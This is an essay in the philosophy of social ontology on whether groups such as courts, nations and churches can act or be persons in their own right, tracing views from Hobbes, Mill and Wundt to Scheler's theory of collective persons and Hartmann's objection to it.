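# Collective persons and group agents: whether a group can act as one subject without being the sum of its members

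## What it means to ask whether a group acts

The theory of group agency is the part of philosophy and social theory concerned with whether a group can itself do, judge or will something, and what kind of thing it would have to be to do so. People assume that it can when they say that a company apologised, a nation went to war or a committee changed its mind. Yet in each case particular people do the speaking, signing and fighting, and it is unclear what, if anything, the group adds. Philosophers of action, economists who study voting and lawyers who deal with corporations have worked on the problem. So did the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928), who held that certain groups are persons in their own right, as individual as any human being.

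Whether a group acts has practical consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, laws that everyone made together have a different standing from laws that one person imposed on the rest. Someone who has been slighted repeatedly also has reason to care whether the slights came from unconnected strangers or from people acting together.

Three judges hear a dispute over a broken contract, discuss it in private and vote. Their court then delivers one verdict, that the defendant must pay. Each judge has an opinion, and a judge may disagree with the verdict, but the parties receive a single ruling, which later courts will cite as the court's. To ask who found against the defendant is to ask for the subject of the act, the one whose act it is. The subject might be each judge separately, the three judges jointly, or the court.

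### Together, as an agent, as a person

"The group did it" can express three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that several people did something together. Even this requires more than a set of separate actions, as an example from the American philosopher John Searle shows. Several people are in a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. On another day the same people make exactly the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece set in that park. They run to the shelter together only on the second day. Searle attributes the difference to intention, since each dancer runs as part of something that "we" are doing.

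Some philosophers doubt that joint action has to be defined by intention. People who each go about their own business may between them severely damage the environment, though none of them intended to and none could have done it alone. Philosophers disagree about whether they do this jointly.

The second claim is that the group is one agent. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both in a broadly rational way. The philosopher Philip Pettit also expects it to revise its representations as the evidence changes. People can act together without forming a single agent. When two friends paint a house, we don't need to suppose that the pair is a third party that wants the house painted. Searle refused to posit a new mind every time people cooperate.

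A person can also belong to a group agent without sharing its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student who does rocket research with money that the United States put into physics to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, she is one of its members, but she has no interest in the space race. She wants a career and has a mortgage to pay. A good theory of how friends paint a house together may therefore explain little about courts or states.

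The strongest claim is that the group is a person, meaning an agent that others can hold responsible and that can answer for itself. A dog has goals and acts on them, but nobody expects it to justify itself. Scheler uses "person" more strictly, for a centre of mental acts that is also a bearer of value. In *Collectivizing Persons and Personifying Collectives*, Szanto (2015) mentions several rights that philosophers have considered for group persons, including the rights to go on existing and to speak freely. He also mentions an argument that corporate persons show all the features of psychopaths because they have neither feelings nor empathy.

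Szanto sets four requirements for any theory of group persons. The group must have more than one member, and its members' mental lives may vary. It must have an integrity of its own as one distinct person, and the group and its members must have some independence from each other. It must have some moral standing in its own right, or be morally accountable, or both. And it must not override the individuals in it. Szanto finds that very few current accounts discuss this last requirement, though it is the one that a member of a powerful group has most reason to care about.

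Lawyers have long argued over whether a corporation's personality is a fiction or a fact. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, held that a multitude becomes one person only when a single representative acts for it with the consent of each member, so that the unity lies in the representative rather than the multitude. The German jurist Otto von Gierke (1841–1921) held that group personality is a social and legal reality, a position that *Philanthropy, Law, and Associational Liberty* traces through his work up to his rector's address of 1902. Legal personality by itself proves little about agency, however, since Hobbes allowed that an overseer can represent a hospital or a bridge, and a bridge is not an agent.

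### What the grammar settles

One might hope to decide the matter by looking at how plural sentences work. If "they are tall" is true of some people, each of them is tall. "They surrounded the house" is different, since no one of them surrounded it. Logicians call the first kind of predicate distributive and the second collective. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004), a predicate P is distributive when it is true by meaning alone that P holds of some things if and only if it holds of each of them. Write *xx* for "some things" and *u* ≺ *xx* for "*u* is one of them", and the condition is

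P(*xx*) ↔ ∀*u* (*u* ≺ *xx* → P(*u*)).

"Is on the table" meets the condition, but "form a circle" does not. McKay (2006) gives more collective examples. Some people can be fifty in number or come from many countries, though neither is true of any one of them.

"Delivered the verdict" is also collective, because no judge delivered it alone. A sentence with a collective predicate is not about the members one at a time, but it may still be about the members taken together rather than about a further thing, such as the court. Even if it is about a further thing, that thing need not be an agent, because collective predicates also apply to objects that do not act, as when chairs form a circle or fence posts surround a house.

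The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has proposed an analysis of action verbs that needs no group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* gives the example "we went to college", which can mean that each of us went, perhaps decades apart (the distributive reading), or that we went together (the collective reading). The two readings differ in the order of the quantifiers. In the distributive reading, for each of us there is an event of going to college with that person as its agent. In the collective reading, there is one event, and each of us is an agent of it. Applied to the court, this analysis gives one act of judging with three agents, and the court itself is not an additional agent.

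A theory of group minds should not rest on the fact that "court" is a singular noun, since "pair" and "flock" are singular nouns too. Nicolas and Payton start from the intuition that a pair of people just is the two people. They admit that number words and distributive predicates fit this intuition badly, and propose a revised semantics to remove the difficulty.

There is a better reason for distinguishing the court from its judges, which is that the court can outlast them. Consider the people who are wearing shoes right now. If one of them had gone barefoot today, she would still have been one of those people; it would only have been false that all of them were wearing shoes. Take her away, and we are talking about different people. Some things, taken as a plurality, thus have their members necessarily:

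*u* ≺ *xx* → □(*xx* exist → *u* ≺ *xx*).

A court does not depend on having particular members. When one of its three judges retires and another takes her seat, it is still the same court, and the old rulings are still its rulings. So the court cannot simply be those three people. It is less clear how far this supports the view that groups can be agents. A river also survives the replacement of its water without being an agent, and a sceptic can reply that "the court" works like "the tenant", a phrase that refers to whoever fills the position at the time.

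### Sum, supervenience and reduction

A sum, as used here, is a whole whose properties are just those of its members added or counted together. The combined weight of the judges is a sum, and so is the number who wear glasses. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took roughly this view of group attitudes, holding that to say a group believes something is to summarise what its members believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if he was right, we have no reason to credit the group with a mind of its own.

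Supervenience is a looser relation. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if the attitudes cannot change unless something about the members changes. Suppose three people stand in a field in an equilateral triangle. The shape depends only on where they stand, and it cannot change unless somebody moves. But none of them is triangular, and the shape is not the total of something each of them has a part of. A whole can therefore depend entirely on its members without being their sum.

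Given a court's rules, what its three judges think, say and sign determines the verdict. But the verdict is more than a tally of their opinions, because it closes the case and binds the parties, which no judge's opinion does.

The words "given the court's rules" matter, though, because those rules and the law that created the court are not facts about what goes on in the three judges. The philosopher Brian Epstein argues that some group action depends on conditions external to the members, such as the history that fixed who counts as a member, or an outside official who must convene the group before its members can act collectively. Two sets of judges might then think and behave identically while only one set was in session. The attitudes of such a group depend on both its members and their institutional surroundings, so the simple formula holds only while the surroundings stay fixed.

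Reduction is more demanding than supervenience. Facts about a group reduce to facts about individuals if one can fully restate or explain them in terms of individuals. The triangle reduces, since anyone who knows where the three people stand can work out its shape. So a whole can reduce to its members without being their sum, and much of the modern argument about group agents concerns whether group attitudes reduce in the same way.

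Pettit and the philosopher Christian List think the resemblance is limited. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), they keep the individualist view that there is nothing mysterious about group agency, but hold that a group agent's judgements may not be directly continuous with its members' judgements on the same matters. In *Group agency* (2011), they argue that such agents exist "over and above" the individuals who compose them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) separates two of their claims, that facts about group agents are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals and that nobody could predict the former from the latter. It contends that neither claim follows from their premises, one of which is that a group agent must often believe what few of its members believe. The triangle suggests why someone might think so, since a property can belong to none of the members and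 still be calculable from facts about them.

### Six answers

Applied to the court, the main answers run as follows.

- There are only individuals, and "the court ruled" is shorthand for what three judges did in relation to one another (social atomism).
- The court is a product of individuals, whose minds in combination yield something with properties that none of them has; the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt called this principle creative synthesis.
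- The group is as basic as the individuals, so that neither is the foundation of the other, which is how Szanto reads Scheler on the groups that Scheler calls collective persons (a court may not be among them).
- The court's act is a pattern of interlocking intentions, in which each judge intends that "we" decide the case and fits her plans to those of her colleagues, as in the work of the American philosopher Michael Bratman.
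- The court is an organised agent, because its procedures give it judgements and goals coherent enough to count as its own, as List and Pettit hold of some groups.
- The court as a single agent is a useful fiction, which lawyers and everyone else do well to keep up although no such agent exists.

Some of these views are compatible. Bratman could be right about the house painters and List and Pettit right about the court, since acting together is different from being one agent. An atomist can accept the useful fiction and remain an atomist. But Scheler and the atomist cannot both be right, because they disagree about individuals as much as about groups. The atomist thinks a person is complete before belonging to anything, and Scheler denies that any such persons exist.

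## Social atomism and Wundt's creative synthesis

Social contract theorists gave the classic statement of the idea that a person is complete before belonging to any group. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes asks his readers to imagine people who have sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and under no obligation to one another. He knew that nobody arrives in the world this way, but he wanted to examine the parts of the state separately, as we must do with a watch to understand it well. These imagined people fear a violent death and cannot rely on each other's promises, so each has reason to submit to a common ruler provided that the others do too. From these premises, which mention only individuals, Hobbes derives a sovereign, a legal order and a single public person.

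John Locke reasoned in the same direction, starting from consent. He argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody comes under political power without agreeing to it. He explained majority rule the same way, arguing that a body of people can move in only one direction at a time and that whoever joins it agrees to go where the majority goes. Jean-Jacques Rousseau is a less clear case, because he held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the act of association produces a collective body with a will of its own. But he also thought that separate individuals must agree before such a body can exist.

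The contract can be read as an account of what would justify authority rather than as history, so it is no great objection to these writers that it never took place. An atomist takes from it an order of explanation in which individuals have their fears, their reasons and their power to make promises before they belong to any group, and a group is whatever they then set up between them.

John Stuart Mill turned this order into a rule of method. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argues that people do not turn into another kind of substance when they come together, and that all their properties in society derive from the laws of individual human nature. He contrasts this with hydrogen and oxygen, which combine to form water, a substance that behaves like neither of them. Mill thought that social causes combine as mechanical forces do, although they are far more numerous and harder to measure.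 If two tugs pull a barge at an angle to each other, for example, we can work out its course from the pull of each tug alone.

Mill held that the same laws of desire, habit and association govern people whether they are alone or in company. He did not suppose that they behave the same way in both cases, since haggling and taking offence require other people. He still took an interest in nations, and *Völkerpsychologie in Germany* notes that he outlined a "science of national character" and meant it to be the centre of a future social science.

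The American psychologist Floyd Allport wrote more polemically. In *Social Psychology* (1924), he attacked writers who explained crowds and nations by a "group mind". He accused them of the group fallacy, which is explaining what happens by the group as a whole instead of by the individuals in it. If a crowd starts smashing windows, saying that a crowd mind has taken over only renames what happened. An explanation in Allport's style would be that one man shouts, his neighbours hear him and shout back louder, and their noise excites him further. On his view, people in a crowd do what they would do alone, "only more so". He added that only individuals are conscious, since consciousness depends on a nervous system and a crowd has none of its own.

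Allport has a good case against anyone who believes that a group has an extra being, over and above its members, that directs them. It is less clear that his case works against Wundt, who had already denied that such a being exists and thought that individuals do not have minds of that sort either.

### Mind as process

Wundt could believe in a collective mind without believing in a collective being because he defined mind as the immediate reality of the mental processes themselves. He calls this the actuality of mind in *Concept of Mind*, a chapter of one of his textbooks. Physicists need the concept of matter, something permanent that underlies change, because they study objects as if no observer were there. But psychologists study experience as people have it, so in Wundt's view they do not need to posit anything underlying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm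 Maximilian Wundt*, he treats even ideas as acts rather than objects with constant properties. Like a conversation, a mind of this kind consists only of what happens in it and how those events are connected.

On Wundt's theory, individuals have no mental substance, so the lack of a group substance does not by itself rule out group minds. He needs to show only that processes in different people connect in a way that forms something new.

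He thought connected processes within one person always do. Wundt (1912), in *An Introduction to Psychology*, gives the example of a piano string. When someone plucks it, the whole string vibrates, and each half, third and quarter also vibrates more weakly. Alone, half of the string would sound one octave above the main note, a third of the string an octave and a fifth above it, and a quarter two octaves above it. A listener who first hears these higher notes separately can then pick them out of the whole string's note by concentrating, but people ordinarily hear a single note with a certain timbre. The overtones are all present in sensation, but they have fused, and the timbre is not an additional note.

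Wundt had a better case in vision than in timbre, which a critic might say is just a number of overtones that we hear indistinctly. In a passage that the historian Merz (1906) quotes, Wundt recalled that he first came to understand creative synthesis by studying how we see space. In his account, we see where a thing is by combining retinal sensations, which differ slightly in quality from one spot to another, with faint sensations of strain that accompany eye movements. Neither kind is spatial by itself, but together they give a field in which things have places and distances. Wundt supported this analysis with cases in which the usual pairing changes. Someone who puts on prismatic spectacles sees straight lines as curved and circles as ovals. After several days the distortions disappear, and they may come back when the spectacles come off. He inferred that people learn the pairing through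 use, and that the space they see depends on it.

Wundt's general principle in *Outlines of Psychology* (1897) is that a mental compound has attributes that are not the mere sum of its elements' attributes, although we can understand them from the elements alone once we have these before us. Some people thought this must conflict with the conservation of energy. Wundt answered that the energy in brain and muscle stays constant while the value and purpose of what a person thinks can grow.

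Wundt also separated explaining a compound from predicting it. We can often trace a complicated thought or a historical change back to its components, though nobody could have predicted it from them, so he called the psychologist "a prophet with his eyes turned towards the past". He allowed that for simple perceptions, the explanation can often be used to predict as well. The same distinction came up in the dispute over whether List and Pettit's group agents are reducible.

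Wundt liked to compare mental synthesis to chemistry. Hatfield (2020), in *Wundt and "Higher Cognition"*, shows that Wundt credited the comparison to Mill, who had written of a "mental chemistry" within the individual mind. Wundt noted that chemists can isolate hydrogen and study it, while nobody ever has a pure sensation on its own. He also came to think that, although chemists may one day derive the properties of water from those of hydrogen and oxygen, psychologists would never manage the equivalent. Mill and Wundt still agree to a surprising extent about the individual mind, but Wundt extended the comparison to society, which Mill refused to do.

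### Language, myth and custom

Wundt turned to *Völkerpsychologie*, the psychology of peoples, for evidence about minds in combination. The philosopher Moritz Lazarus had coined the name in 1851, and Wundt wrote ten volumes under it between 1900 and 1920. Researchers cannot run an experiment on the growth of a language, but languages, myths and customs, unlike passing sensations, last long enough to study repeatedly.

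In *Development of Mental Communities*, another of his textbook chapters, Wundt begins with deaf children who have had no schooling. They develop a language of gestures among themselves, pointing, drawing outlines in the air and showing feelings with their faces. They can combine these signs to express wishes, ask questions and tell stories, but Wundt believed that such a language has no signs for abstract concepts. He thought speech began in a similar way, with sounds whose link to their meaning was plain. As a community used speech, its sounds and meanings changed until a word was only an external sign for an idea. Many words lost their concrete sense altogether and came to stand for general concepts, and Wundt saw abstract thinking as a product of this history.

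He underrated gesture, since established sign languages express abstractions as readily as spoken ones do. But those languages also developed in communities, so this correction, if anything, supports his argument.

Wundt thought that myths begin when people project their own feelings onto the things around them. A fearful person sees a demon where a hopeful one sees a protecting spirit. These ideas start in individual minds, and communities then fix them, pass them on through language and gradually change them. Customs develop in a similar way. Wundt traced funeral feasts to ancestor worship, and many forms of greeting to the ceremonies of prayer. Once people forget the original motive, a custom may survive as a habit or take on a new social purpose. Wundt called the general pattern the heterogony of ends, in which an action has effects that nobody intended, and these effects become motives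 for later actions.

Wundt concluded that when individuals unite, they produce things that each of them has only the beginnings of. He used "collective consciousness" for the way a community's ideas and feelings are connected, and "collective will" for its shared volitional tendencies. He held that both have "just as much reality as the individual consciousness itself", but that they are nothing apart from what goes on in individuals. He thought that anyone who looks for a mythological being behind the words has grossly misunderstood them.

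Wundt criticized social contract theory just as strongly. He said its defenders treat what communities produce as inventions designed for some useful end, and the community itself as a voluntary union, a view he called psychologically untenable. A contract theorist who only wants to justify authority can ignore this objection, but it is more of a problem for an atomist who thinks people are complete before society. If abstract thought depends on language, and language on a community, then the people Hobbes imagined springing from the earth like mushrooms could not have framed the terms of their contract.

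Atomists can answer the evidence from culture by pointing out that every step in Wundt's history of language is something an individual does. One speaker stretches a word, another picks it up, and a child learns the new sense. Footpaths form across a field in a similar way, as each walker follows the grass that others have flattened, and nobody thinks the walkers have a collective mind. Wundt would have accepted much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that there is no general law of mental life that the laws of individual consciousness do not already contain. Mill could have agreed, but Wundt counted creative synthesis among those laws, so he could expect people in society to follow them and still produce something with new properties. His case for a collective mind therefore depends on whether creative synthesis works across people.

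### What does the combining?

Wundt distinguishes two ways in which a single mind combines its contents. Fusion, as in the piano note and the field of vision, happens passively. Thinking requires apperception, his term for the active attention that brings something into focus and relates it to other things. He held that someone who begins a sentence already has the whole thought dimly in mind. Attention then picks out the subject, the predicate and the rest in turn while keeping them related, which is why people can finish a long sentence without losing their way.

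One of Wundt's experiments shows that some judgments depend on having all the parts in one mind. A listener hears a row of metronome beats, alternately strong and weak, and after a short pause hears another row. The listener can tell at once if the second row is a single beat longer or shorter. This works for rows of up to sixteen beats, or forty if the listener groups them in a more complex rhythm. Wundt concluded that all the beats in a row must still be present together in consciousness when the last one sounds.

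If sixteen people instead hear one beat each, there are as many sensations as before, but none of them can tell whether the second row was longer, and there seems to be nobody else who could. William James had made the same point about mental combination in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He wrote that if twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, then however hard each thinks of his word, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

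Wundt made the difficulty worse by saying that his principles hold only as far as mental processes interconnect. He said it would make no sense to apply the law of combination to processes that "do not stand in any relation in the single consciousness". The thoughts of two different people seem to be a clear example of such processes.

Wundt might reply that speech supplies the connection, since he made it the precondition of every mental community. If the sixteen listeners call out what they hear, one of them can put the row together. She needs the others to do this, but the synthesis takes place in her own mind, through her own attention. Much of the history of language may have gone like this, with each speaker combining and altering what earlier speakers left behind, and an atomist can accept that history as it stands.

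A further reply starts from passive fusion. Hatfield points out that spatial ideas, in Wundt's account, form without attention, correcting some historians who had seen attention at work in all of Wundt's mental compounds. Perhaps, then, the ideas of a community can fuse although the community has no attention of its own. This helps somewhat with collective consciousness, although all of Wundt's examples of fusion occur within one person. It helps much less with collective will, because Wundt regarded apperception as itself an inner act of will, which makes it hard to understand, in his terms, a will without any unifying attention. "Common volitional tendencies" are weaker than a collective will, since three judges may all lean towards the plaintiff before anyone has decided the case.

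Wundt's best defence is probably the theory of actuality. If a single mind is only a set of connected processes, its unity may be a matter of degree, and a community may have the same kind of unity in a lower degree. Wundt came close to this when he wrote that the interconnections in a community differ "in essential respects" from those in an individual and are just as real. He did not say which respects he meant. If one of them is that nobody in the community is aware of the whole, in the way that one person is aware of a whole sentence, then he has conceded what James's example was meant to show. Real interconnections are also not enough to give a community a will, because the dealings of buyers and sellers in a market are real and we do not conclude that the market wills anything.

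Wundt went further in his metaphysics. Merz describes his idea of a universal collective will, which Wundt identified with the divine and of which separate wills are only manifestations. Such a will could unify the separate wills. But Wundt held that nothing in experience can adequately represent this idea, and it reverses the order of his psychology, where the collective will is nothing apart from individuals. Merz also reports that Wundt saw the collective will as an ideal that individual wills gradually realise through their combined effort, so even on this account it does not yet fully exist.

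Metaphysics aside, Wundt is closer to Mill than his talk of collective minds suggests. Both begin with individuals and explain the group from them, although Mill thinks the effects of individuals add up and Wundt thinks they combine into something new. Wundt insists that a community shapes its members from a very early age, so he never supposed that ready-made adults come together to form societies. But he thinks that speech, on which every community depends, starts in the expressive movements of individuals, and he describes mental communities as developing "from individual existences". Scheler claimed that collective persons are as basic as their members, which neither account allows.

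## Scheler's argument that a collective person is neither a sum nor a synthesis

Scheler argued for collective persons in *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values*, his main work on ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* dates the book's two parts to 1913 and 1916. Much of the book attacks Kant's ethics, and Scheler discusses collective persons late in it, after explaining what he thinks a person is. As a phenomenologist, he tried to describe how things appear to the people who experience them before asking what causes the experience.

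### A person as a centre of acts

On Scheler's reading, Kant's ethics treats a person as whatever reasons and wills by rational laws. Scheler (1916, *Jahrbuch für Philosophie und phänomenologische Forschung*) objected that people could not then differ from one another as persons, because rational laws are the same for everyone. Whatever did make them different, such as their bodies or what had happened to them, would have nothing to do with their being persons. Scheler thought that each of us is an individual simply as a person, without anything added from outside.

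Scheler agreed with Kant in rejecting the soul-substance, a permanent mental thing that holds experiences as a peg holds coats. For Scheler, a person is the unity of experiencing that she lives through directly. Suppose a woman remembers a letter from her brother, forgives him for it and decides to visit him. Remembering, forgiving and deciding are different kinds of act, and the person is the one centre from which she performs them all. Scheler held that the whole person is present in each act, although there is more to her than any one of them.

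He also held that an act can never be an object. The woman can look inward and observe her anger, but she can't observe her looking in the same way, because it exists only while she does it. The "I" that people find when they look inward is one object among others, so Scheler did not identify it with the person. He took the person to be the one who performs the acts. Wundt had also rejected the soul-substance, but he took the mind to consist of connected processes.

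### From social acts to a collective person

Scheler does not number the steps of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is a centre of acts and not a soul-substance.
2. Some acts, such as promising, commanding and loving, are social by nature.
3. People also experience things with one another, and this experiencing has a subject of its own.
4. Social acts and self-directed acts, such as respecting oneself, are equally original, so that neither kind derives from the other.
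5. A person exists as an individual person in her self-directed acts, and a collective person exists in social acts. So neither of them is the foundation of the other.

One thing is the foundation of another here if it could exist without the other, but the other could not exist without it. Atomists think that individuals are the foundation of groups. Scheler attributes the reverse view to Aristotle, who he says treats a person as only a member of a community, above all of the state, with no value apart from that membership. Scheler rejects both views. He also rejects the social contract, even as a standard for judging how a community should be ordered, so Locke could not answer him by saying that the contract was only meant to justify authority.

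Scheler calls an act social if it can find fulfilment only in a community. The idea of fulfilment comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. When someone expects a visitor, the visitor's arrival fulfils the expectation, but the expectation is directed at that visitor even if he never comes. A promise calls for someone to receive it in much the same way. Scheler's other examples include obeying, vowing, sympathising, and kinds of love such as a mother's love or love of one's country. The self-directed acts include self-love and examining one's conscience. He counts judging as neutral between the two classes, so his argument does not rest on acts such as a court's verdict.

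The third premise concerns co-experiencing, which is living through something with others, as distinct from knowing that they live through it too. Scheler denies that we can analyse it as each person's experience plus their knowledge of each other. Everything people live through in this way makes up the world of their community, and the collective person is the subject to whom this world belongs. He reserves the term for a few kinds of group, including nations, states and churches, and he thinks each is a member of a larger collective person.

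Scheler compares our awareness of community to our awareness of nature. We see a tree as part of a landscape that continues beyond what we can see, without having to infer this. In the same way, he says, a person is aware of herself in each of her acts as a member of some wider community. He concludes that community is as basic to a person as the outer world and her own inner world. He therefore thinks historians should not define a people by its territory or biological race, since the idea of a community does not depend on any idea from the natural sciences.

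### Crusoe without England

Scheler illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe who, unlike Defoe's, has never met another person or seen any trace of one. Scheler claims that this man would still experience himself as a member of a community, because he would be ready to love, thank or obey someone and would feel that these acts were unfulfilled with no one there. In his book on sympathy, Scheler adds that the man would think he belonged to a community but had yet to meet anyone in it, and would not conclude that he was alone in the world.

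This thought experiment would be hard to carry out, since a child who grew up without human company would not learn to speak. But even if Scheler is right about what the man would feel, his ancestry could explain the feeling without a community. A bird that grows up alone may still perform its courtship display, because it descends from birds that had mates. Crusoe also comes from a social species, so on this explanation his feeling of lack would be evidence about his ancestors.

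Scheler partly concedes this. He says that "at least" the meaning of community and its possible existence need no empirical proof, and that whether anything ever fulfils Crusoe's awareness makes no difference to its meaning. This is reasonable as a claim about meaning, but it implies only that a person has an idea of community by nature. If collective persons are as basic as individual ones, a collective person must exist wherever an individual does, and it is hard to see which one Crusoe belongs to.

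Outside the thought experiment, individuals seem able to exist without any particular collective person. In 1947 the Allies abolished the Prussian state, Scheler's own example of a collective person, and millions of people who had belonged to it carried on with their lives. Scheler could answer that they still belonged to other collective persons, such as their churches, and that he never tied a person's existence to one state. That is fair, but the argument then depends again on Crusoe, the only person in it without an actual community.

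Scheler did not always treat the individual and the community as equally original. Szanto notes that in Scheler's later sociology of knowledge, the "We" comes before the "I", both in development and in its specific content. The claim about development is compatible with equal originality, since a child might think of herself as a member of a family before she thinks of herself as separate from it, even if neither individual nor community depends on the other by nature. The claim about content is harder to reconcile with equal originality.

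### What he denies

In the course of the argument, Scheler rules out six ways of understanding a collective person.

- It is not a sum. Its properties are not compounds of its members' properties, and adding up the members' private worlds would not give its world.
- It is not a collection, whether an artificial one, like a category in a table of statistics, or a real one, like the stars in the sky.
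- It is not the result of individuals acting on one another.
- It is not a synthesis that someone performs by gathering individuals together in thought.
- It has no collective soul. Scheler denies that individuals have a soul-substance, and he calls a collective one an absurdity.
- It is not an individual of wider scope, a sort of giant who thinks and feels as we do.

He also denies that a collective person relates to individuals as a general kind relates to its instances. "Nation" is a general concept, but a particular nation is as much an individual as any of its citizens.

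Scheler does not mention Wundt in this argument, so we can say only that his denials apply to Wundt's doctrine of creative synthesis. The shared word "synthesis" is a little misleading, because Scheler means something a person does, as when an astronomer groups stars into a constellation, whereas much of Wundt's synthesis happens without anyone doing it. Wundt's doctrine conflicts more directly with Scheler's denials that a collective person arises by composition or results from interaction. For Scheler, it isn't enough that a product has properties its elements lack, because the elements would still come first.

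### A consciousness that nobody has in full

Scheler thinks a collective person has a consciousness of its own. He means "consciousness-of", the way an act is directed at something, and he says the group's consciousness is different from and independent of its members'. He expects this to seem paradoxical only to people who think there is one consciousness per body or per soul-substance.

A Catholic who recites the creed at Mass is joining in something that began long before she was born and that people in other countries may be doing at the same moment. She knows that she doesn't know everything her Church believes and hopes for. For Scheler, every member experiences a collective person in this way. She experiences only part of it, and she is aware that it lasts longer than she does, contains more and can do more. He holds that its consciousness exists in hers, as a direction that her own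 acts take.

Szanto calls this consciousness trans-individual, meaning that it runs through the members, and denies that it is a collective mind above them. He compares it to Husserl's account of perception, in which we see a house although only its front is in view. But an experience, unlike the back of a house, can't exist unless someone has it. So someone must have the parts of the Church's experience that this woman lacks. If other members have them, the whole looks like a sum. If only the Church has them, there is a mind above the members. Scheler would presumably say that other members have them, and that the total is more than a sum because each member experiences her share as a share in something common. But an atomist can accept that description, since it concerns what each member's experience is like.

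Members can come and go while the collective person stays the same. Scheler says that members are freely variable and in principle replaceable, since they die or leave in other ways, and that one individual can belong to both a state and a church. In Szanto's modern terms, a collective person is multiply realisable, like a melody that musicians can play on different instruments. Scheler means only that someone else can take a member's place. He also holds that nobody in a collective person can take over another's responsibility, and that a person's value as an individual does not depend on her value as a member. As with the court and its judges, a group is not a person just because it outlasts its members.

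### His diagnosis of atomism

In a note to the argument, Scheler traces social atomism to two mistakes. Atomists picture souls as points, each complete in itself and outside all the others. They also think we know other minds only by analogy. On this theory, someone who sees a man smile remembers that she smiles when she is pleased, and infers that he is pleased. If both ideas were right, people would start out closed off from one another and would have to construct any community afterwards.

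In his book on sympathy, Scheler argues against the view that we know other minds by analogy with our own. Babies respond to faces long before they could reason in this way. We seldom see our own faces and know our smiles mostly by how they feel, so we have little to compare with what we see in other people. We also recognise fear in a bird, whose movements are hardly like ours. And strictly speaking, the inference would lead each of us only to another instance of our own self, not to someone else's. These are good objections to the analogy as an account of how we first come to know other people, though it might still help justify our belief in other minds afterwards.

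But this diagnosis of atomism fits the actual atomists badly. Hobbes was a materialist who rejected immaterial souls. Mill defended the argument from analogy, but he thought of the mind as a series of feelings, not a substance. Allport based his case against group minds on nervous systems, not souls. Scheler's denial that there must be one consciousness to each body bears more directly on Allport's case, but it is a different argument, and the failure of the argument from analogy is not enough to support it.

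### Does a promise need a collective subject?

Most of Scheler's examples are acts directed at other people, and these alone imply nothing about whether a subject can consist of several people. Even if promising is social by nature, as Scheler says, a promise can belong to one person. If Anna promises Ben to return his book, Ben has to hear her and take her at her word, but the promise is Anna's. Adolf Reinach, who worked with Scheler on Husserl's yearbook, had analysed promising in 1913, and his account needs only these two people to explain why Ben now has a claim and Anna an obligation. Similarly, a general's command needs a soldier to obey it, but the two do not issue it together.

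Scheler therefore relies heavily on the premise that co-experiencing has a subject of its own. Even if two people who live through something together have a single experience between them, that experience could belong to both, much as on Ludwig's account one event can have several agents. Scheler needs a reason to prefer one collective subject to several individual ones, but he mostly offers a description of what sharing an experience is like.

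Having its own subject would not make a group a person either. Scheler says that a close community, such as a family, is the subject of a stream of experience that runs between its members, yet he does not count it as a collective person. A collective person must fully satisfy his definition of a person as a centre from which acts of many kinds proceed. Because he rejects the soul-substance, he need not find one in a nation. But he then has to explain what unites a nation's acts in one centre, and he can't point to anyone who lives through all of them, as he can with the woman who forgives her brother.

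The equal originality of persons also does not seem to follow from the equal originality of acts. Perhaps nobody could respect herself unless she were also capable of love and promises. That would count against atomism, since a person would then need at least the possibility of other people. But those people could all be individuals rather than collective persons.

Szanto thinks that Scheler spoke of collective persons mainly because of his theory of value. Scheler held that the highest social values belong to certain communities and that only persons can bear such values, so he concluded that these communities are persons. This argument avoids the difficulties about promises and shared experience, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that a nation or a church is valuable because of what it does for people.

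### Hartmann's objection

Nicolai Hartmann adopted much of Scheler's theory of values but rejected collective persons in his *Ethik* of 1926. Da Re explains in *Person, Gesamtperson und Geistiges Sein* that the objection comes from Hartmann's view that reality has layers. Matter is at the bottom, followed by organic life, conscious subjects and persons. Each layer depends on the one below it and adds something new. A person must therefore be a conscious subject, though an animal can be one without being a person. Hartmann's persons are free, know their own acts and can give an account of them.

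Hartmann held that states and churches cannot be persons because they are not conscious subjects. He granted that larger structures shape individuals and that many people can take part in one collective act. From this he concluded only that there is a consciousness of community, and that it exists solely in individuals.

Scheler had already replied to a similar objection. He warned against treating a collective person as a larger individual and then demanding that it have the kind of consciousness only individuals have. He compared this to a mistake Husserl found in Berkeley, who treated the general kind "triangle" as if it were one more triangle. Berkeley would believe in the kind only if someone could imagine a single triangle that was neither right-angled nor oblique and yet both at once. Scheler's warning is sensible, but Hartmann does not require a larger individual, only some subject,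 apart from the people in the group, that knows what the group is doing.

Scheler could also reply that a person need not be a subject in Hartmann's sense. He separated the person from the "I", which allowed him to think of God as a person who is not a subject. Da Re reports that Hartmann considered this separation a mistake. Even without that objection, the reply would not give Scheler everything he needs. He defined a person as a unity of experiencing, so something has to do the experiencing in a collective person even if that person has no "I". Scheler and Hartmann both locate this experiencing in the members, but they disagree about whose consciousness of community it is. Hartmann's view is simpler, so it seems to be up to Scheler to show that an experience that occurs only in individuals can belong to something else.

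Da Re defends Scheler with the example of a politician who disagrees with a decision of her own party. She can depart from the party's line and remain a member, so the party is more than the total of its members' opinions. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a group's view is the sum of its members' views. But Hartmann could accept it, because a party may arrive at its line by following its rules without being conscious of anything.

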